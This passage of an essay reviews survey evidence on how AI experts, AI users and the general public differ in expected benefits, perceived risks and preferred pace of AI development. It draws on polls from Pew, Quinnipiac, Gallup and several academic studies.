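For *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (2022), Ehret surveyed 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China in 2019. Each participant saw five pairs of algorithms and said which of each pair the government should prohibit. The algorithms differed in how many jobs they would create, how much unemployment they would cause, and ethical features such as discrimination and privacy. Both the economic and the ethical features strongly affected people's choices.

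Because job gains and unemployment varied separately, the design separated a lack of benefit from an expected harm, which few opinion polls do. But participants had to prohibit one algorithm in every pair, even if they would have allowed both, so their choices show which kinds of AI they would restrict first, not whether they want any restriction. The features did not include a risk of catastrophe, and no Americans took part.

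In Lundgren and Tallberg's choice experiment on regulation, which included Americans, respondents preferred safety over innovation for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in purpose but not in how much good AI would do or how much danger a rule would prevent, so someone might have chosen safety because innovation seemed worthless or because the danger seemed great.

A better test would ask people to choose between different pauses. One might delay new cancer treatments by a year and lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, while another might delay only better chatbots and lower it by 0.1 points. Respondents would also need the option of no pause. If the size of the lost benefit affected their choices much more than the reduction in risk did, that would support the idea that expected benefit matters more. But the experiment would have to present the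 treatments as certain to arrive, because reactions in the Engagious focus groups suggest that many people would not otherwise believe in them. The results would therefore show how people weigh benefits they accept for the sake of argument.

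## How views differ between AI researchers, regular users and the wider public

Most AI experts already think AI will do a lot of good, which is hard to persuade people of in an experiment. If expected benefit determines how fast people want AI to develop, experts should be less keen than the public to slow it, even if both groups think catastrophe is equally likely. The same should be true of people who use AI every day and find it helpful. Comparing these groups is less reliable than an experiment because they also differ in income, age and much else. But the gap in expected benefit between experts and the public is far larger than any that a mock news article has produced.

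### How much good experts expect

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 AI experts, drawn from lists of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Both groups answered in the second half of 2024.

| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI is more likely to benefit me than harm me | 76% | 24% |
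| AI is more likely to harm me than benefit me | 15% | 43% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| I am extremely or very concerned about AI eliminating jobs | 25% | 56% |
| I worry more that government will regulate AI too little than too much | 56% | About 60% |

Among both experts and the public, men expected more good from AI than women did, and most of the experts were men. But the larger share of men among experts explains little of the gap between the two groups. Experts were about three times as likely as members of the public of the same sex to expect a positive effect on the country (63% versus 22% among men, and 36% versus 12% among women).

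The public is more hopeful about some uses than others. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, 44% of the public and 84% of experts expect AI to be good for medical care. For the economy, the figures are 21% and 69%.

Experts were also much less worried than the public about lost jobs. If experts are less keen to slow AI, this could be because they expect less ordinary harm, rather than more good. But similar shares of experts (70%) and the public (66%) were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI.

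Part of the gap in expected benefit may come from different forecasts of how widely people will use AI. Stanford HAI reports that experts expect AI to spread through workplaces far faster than the public expects. Someone who thinks few workplaces will use AI has less reason to expect much good from it, even if they think it works well.

### What pace researchers want

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI conferences or journals. In answer to one question, respondents said what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 5% chose "much slower" and 30% "somewhat slower", while 27% chose the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster".

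Among the researchers, 35% preferred slower progress and 38% preferred faster. In the AIMS survey of American adults a few months earlier, 49% thought AI was developing too fast and only 2.5% thought it was too slow. The gap between the two groups was about 14 points on wanting AI slower and about 36 points on wanting it faster. The questions were not identical. Researchers had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they didn't have to worry that a slowdown would let a rival country get ahead. That should have made a slowdown more attractive to them, yet a smaller share of researchers than of the public wanted one.

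Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of these researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and the median estimate was 5% or 10%. But 68% thought that AI that outperforms people at every task was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Nearly half of this group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

This is roughly what the low-benefit explanation predicts, since people with a high *b* can think AI quite dangerous and still not want it slowed. Researchers may also prefer other ways of reducing the risk, such as more safety research, which could lower it without delaying the benefits. In the same survey, 70% thought society should give more priority to AI safety research, twice the share who preferred slower progress.

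The comparison is weaker because it is unclear whether the public saw about as much danger as researchers did. In an April 2023 Rethink Priorities poll, 22% of American adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years. It is hard to tell whether this means the public was less worried, because "moderately likely" could mean 10% to one person and 40% to another. Even numerical estimates depend heavily on wording. Grace and colleagues mention a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked.

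In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by asking 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters the same questions, also in October 2023. Participants rated 18 possible harms, from lost privacy to human extinction, on how likely they were in the next decade or two and how damaging they would be. They then chose between accelerating AI progress, maintaining its current rate, slowing it down and pausing it indefinitely.

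Voters rated the harms as both more likely and more damaging than experts did. They also rated existential catastrophes as more likely, though both groups thought these less likely than economic or ethical harms. Voters were more likely than experts to want to slow or pause AI rather than maintain its pace or accelerate it. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (χ² = 56 with 3 degrees of freedom).

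When experts and voters answered the same questions, they saw the risks differently. Voters may have been keener to slow AI because they thought it more dangerous, because they expected less good from it, or both. The survey had no questions about benefits, so it can't separate these reasons. It also presented the question about the pace of AI development as a response to "risks from advanced AI", after 36 questions about possible harms. This probably made slowing down seem more natural to both groups, though not necessarily equally.

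Distrust of companies doesn't seem to explain the gap in this survey. About 26% of voters thought AI companies should manage most of the risks, compared with about 15% of experts, so the group keener to slow AI was also more willing to leave its risks to the companies. However, the only other options were national governments and international bodies, and some voters may have chosen companies because they trusted governments even less.

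### Agreement about rules

Experts and the public disagreed about the pace of AI but largely agreed about regulation. McClain and colleagues found a 52-point gap in the share who expected to benefit personally from AI, but almost no gap in the share who worried about too little regulation.

In O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' model of American attitudes, perceived benefit had little to do with support for regulation. The researchers also surveyed 425 people they called experts, who had just finished a graduate course on AI in an online master's program. On five-point scales, this group rated AI's benefit to themselves 1.04 points higher than the public did, and its benefit to society 0.82 points higher. Their support for government regulation differed from the public's by only 0.02 points. They were slightly more supportive of "careful management", by 0.28 points.

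If people wanted regulation mainly because they expected little good from AI, these students should have wanted much less regulation. But they were more liberal than the public and placed less value on individualism. This may have made them more willing to accept government rules, which could have offset an effect of perceived benefit. Only about 12% worked directly in AI, so most were not specialists.

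Many regulations would only slightly reduce the benefit people get from AI, but a slowdown could delay it. So even when experts and the public support regulation equally in surveys, that is poor evidence that they would also agree about a slowdown.

### Who the experts are

Experts who answer surveys may not be typical of their field. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed about 8,000 AI researchers, and 120 (1.5%) took part. Their average age was 32. People who were unusually worried about AI, or unusually annoyed by such worries, may have been more likely to reply. Among the voters, some groups were so underrepresented that their answers needed heavy weighting, which left the voter sample about as informative as a random sample of 140 people.

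Grace and colleagues got a higher response rate, 15%. They kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong opinions, and they checked for bias and found none that would change the results much. Still, all of these surveys are at least two years old, and the two that asked experts about pace are three years old. AI has changed a great deal since then, and researchers may now prefer a different pace.

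Experts also have a personal stake in AI. Some of the 76% of experts who say that AI will benefit them may be thinking of their salaries. That is a real benefit and a good reason not to want a slowdown, but a warehouse worker couldn't share it just by learning more about AI. Researchers could also lose their funding in a slowdown, which gives them a motive to believe that AI is safe.

Comparing university and company researchers can help show whether self-interest influences their views. McClain and colleagues found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. But Grace and colleagues found that the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% in both academia and industry. These matching estimates don't rule out self-interest, because academics who study AI also gain from its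 success.

### People who use AI a lot

Groups that use AI more tend to expect more good from it. Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,397 American adults in March 2026 and reported the answers by job type and household income.

| Group | Employed people who use AI in their job | Adults who expect more good than harm in daily life |
|---|---|---|
| White-collar workers | 49% | 43% |
| Blue-collar workers | 18% | 32% |
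| Household income over $200,000 | 62% | 52% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 11% | 26% |

These figures don't show that using AI makes people more hopeful. An accountant, for example, may use it because she already expects it to save her time. Income could also affect both whether people use AI and how hopeful they are, since well-paid people often have jobs in which a chatbot is useful, and they often have savings to protect them if things go badly.

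The reasons people give for not using chatbots suggest that they often stay away because they expect little benefit. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) reports that six in ten non-users called lack of interest a major reason, while less than a third said the same of not knowing how to use one. About seven in ten non-users said they were unlikely to try one in the next year, so many people who see no benefit in chatbots will not get the experience that might change their minds.

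Using AI can also change people's opinion of it. In the British experiment, doing a few tasks with ChatGPT made people see more benefit in AI and want fewer limits on it. Use and opinion therefore probably influence each other, and a poll can't show how much of the difference between users and non-users comes from each effect.

Groups that expect more good from AI are sometimes also more worried about it. In a Quinnipiac poll, 40% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI expected it to do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 22% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The more knowledgeable group was also more likely to be *very concerned* about AI (50% versus 31%). Bryson Gillette found the same combination among people who scored high on knowledge of AI.

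Pew's February 2026 survey is more useful for testing whether AI users are more likely to prefer faster development, because it included a question about the pace of development. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of the 5,119 adults surveyed used chatbots and 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. So at least 12% of adults, or about a quarter of chatbot users, both used chatbots and thought AI was advancing too quickly. The true share could be much higher.

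Differences between age groups suggest that using AI has little influence on people's views of its pace. About 63% of adults under 50 used chatbots, while roughly three-quarters of those 65 and older never did. Yet the share who thought AI was advancing too quickly was between 61% and 65% in every age group. Greater use did not make younger people more hopeful. Only 14% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a positive effect on society, and 48% expected a negative one. The age comparison is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if people both used AI more and came to expect more good from it.

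Asian Americans are a better test, because they used AI more and expected more benefit from it. Seven in ten used chatbots, and about half did so daily. They were also the only racial or ethnic group in which more people expected AI to affect them positively (41%) than negatively (20%). Among all adults, these shares were 23% and 31%. Yet about six in ten or more Asian respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly, as did similar shares of White and Hispanic respondents. Black adults were somewhat less likely to think so, although they expected less benefit from AI.

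This counts against a simple version of the low-benefit explanation, in which the groups that expect the most good from AI want the least slowing. At least three in ten Asian adults must have used chatbots and still found the pace too fast. The comparison is limited because Pew interviewed Asian adults only in English, and because what people expect for themselves may matter less than what they expect for society. Other differences between Asian adults and the rest of the country could also hide the effect of expected benefit. Asian adults who expected a lot from AI may have been less keen to slow it than those who expected little, even though the group as a whole resembled the rest of the country.

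The difference between men and women fits the low-benefit explanation better. Women were more likely than men to think the pace was too fast (68% versus 58%). Among women, 17% expected a positive effect on their own lives and 33% a negative one, while men were evenly split. Similar shares of men and women used chatbots, so having tried one can't explain the gap. But in the Quinnipiac poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned about AI, so the high-risk explanation, or concern about ordinary harm, could account for the difference equally well.

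### Rising use and worsening opinion

Over the past year, opinion of AI has worsened as more people have used it. We would expect the opposite if experiencing AI's benefits made people stop wanting it slowed. The table shows results from Quinnipiac's April 2025 and March 2026 polls, taken from the trend tables of the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
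| Have used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |
| Have used AI to analyze data | 17% | 27% |
| Have never used AI tools | 33% | 27% |
| AI will do more good than harm in my daily life | 38% | 34% |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% | 55% |
| No opinion on good or harm | 18% | 11% |
| AI will reduce the number of job opportunities | 56% | 70% |

The share of people expecting more harm than good rose by 11 points, while the share expecting more good fell by 4 and the share with no opinion fell by 7. On balance, the rise owed more to undecided people forming a view than to optimistic people changing theirs. The largest change in opinion in the table is the 14-point rise in the share who expected fewer jobs, which suggests that expected harm has grown more than expected benefit has shrunk.

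Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found a similar change. The share of adults who thought AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. It rose most among adults under 30, from 36% to 47%. The share of this age group who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 62% to 75%. More Americans described themselves as knowledgeable about AI than two years earlier.

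Over a longer period, the relation between use and opinion is less clear. In Gallup's polling, 40% of respondents said in 2023 that AI does more harm than good, almost the same share as in 2026. According to Gottfried and colleagues, the share of adults who used ChatGPT rose from 18% to 44% over the same three years, though Pew changed the question slightly in 2026. Opinion improved from 2023 to 2025 and then worsened over the past year, while use kept growing, so the two periods could lead to opposite conclusions about how experience with AI affects opinion.

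Using AI may even have kept opinion from worsening further. More people could have started using AI and found it helpful while news of job cuts and data centers' electricity use made everyone more pessimistic. Or perhaps opinion worsened mainly among the half of adults who don't use chatbots. Quinnipiac and Gallup report totals for each year, so their results don't show whether the people who started using AI were the ones who changed their minds.

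Another possibility is that experience teaches people about both benefit and harm. A copywriter who finds that a chatbot halves her working hours learns that it is useful, but also that her employer may soon need half as many copywriters. In the earlier model, her *b* and *h* both rise. If *h* rises more, she will want AI slowed more than she did before she tried it. The Quinnipiac poll fits this explanation, because the share of employed people who worried that AI would make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30% as use increased.

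People can also find chatbots helpful without expecting AI as a whole to benefit them. In the Pew survey, 30% of adults, or about six in ten chatbot users, said that chatbots help their productivity. But only 23% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on their own lives over the next 20 years, so at least 7% found chatbots helpful for productivity but did not expect to benefit from AI overall. Fewer adults said that chatbots help their happiness (8%) or their relationships (6%).

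Support for slowing AI also seems to have grown along with its use. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 49% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 63% in Pew's survey of February 2026. The two surveys used different samples and wording, so the real increase may be smaller or larger than 14 points. There is no sign that ordinary use of chatbots has made the public as a whole less keen to slow AI. However, these surveys don't measure how people would react to a much larger benefit, such as an effective treatment for a disease that runs in their family.
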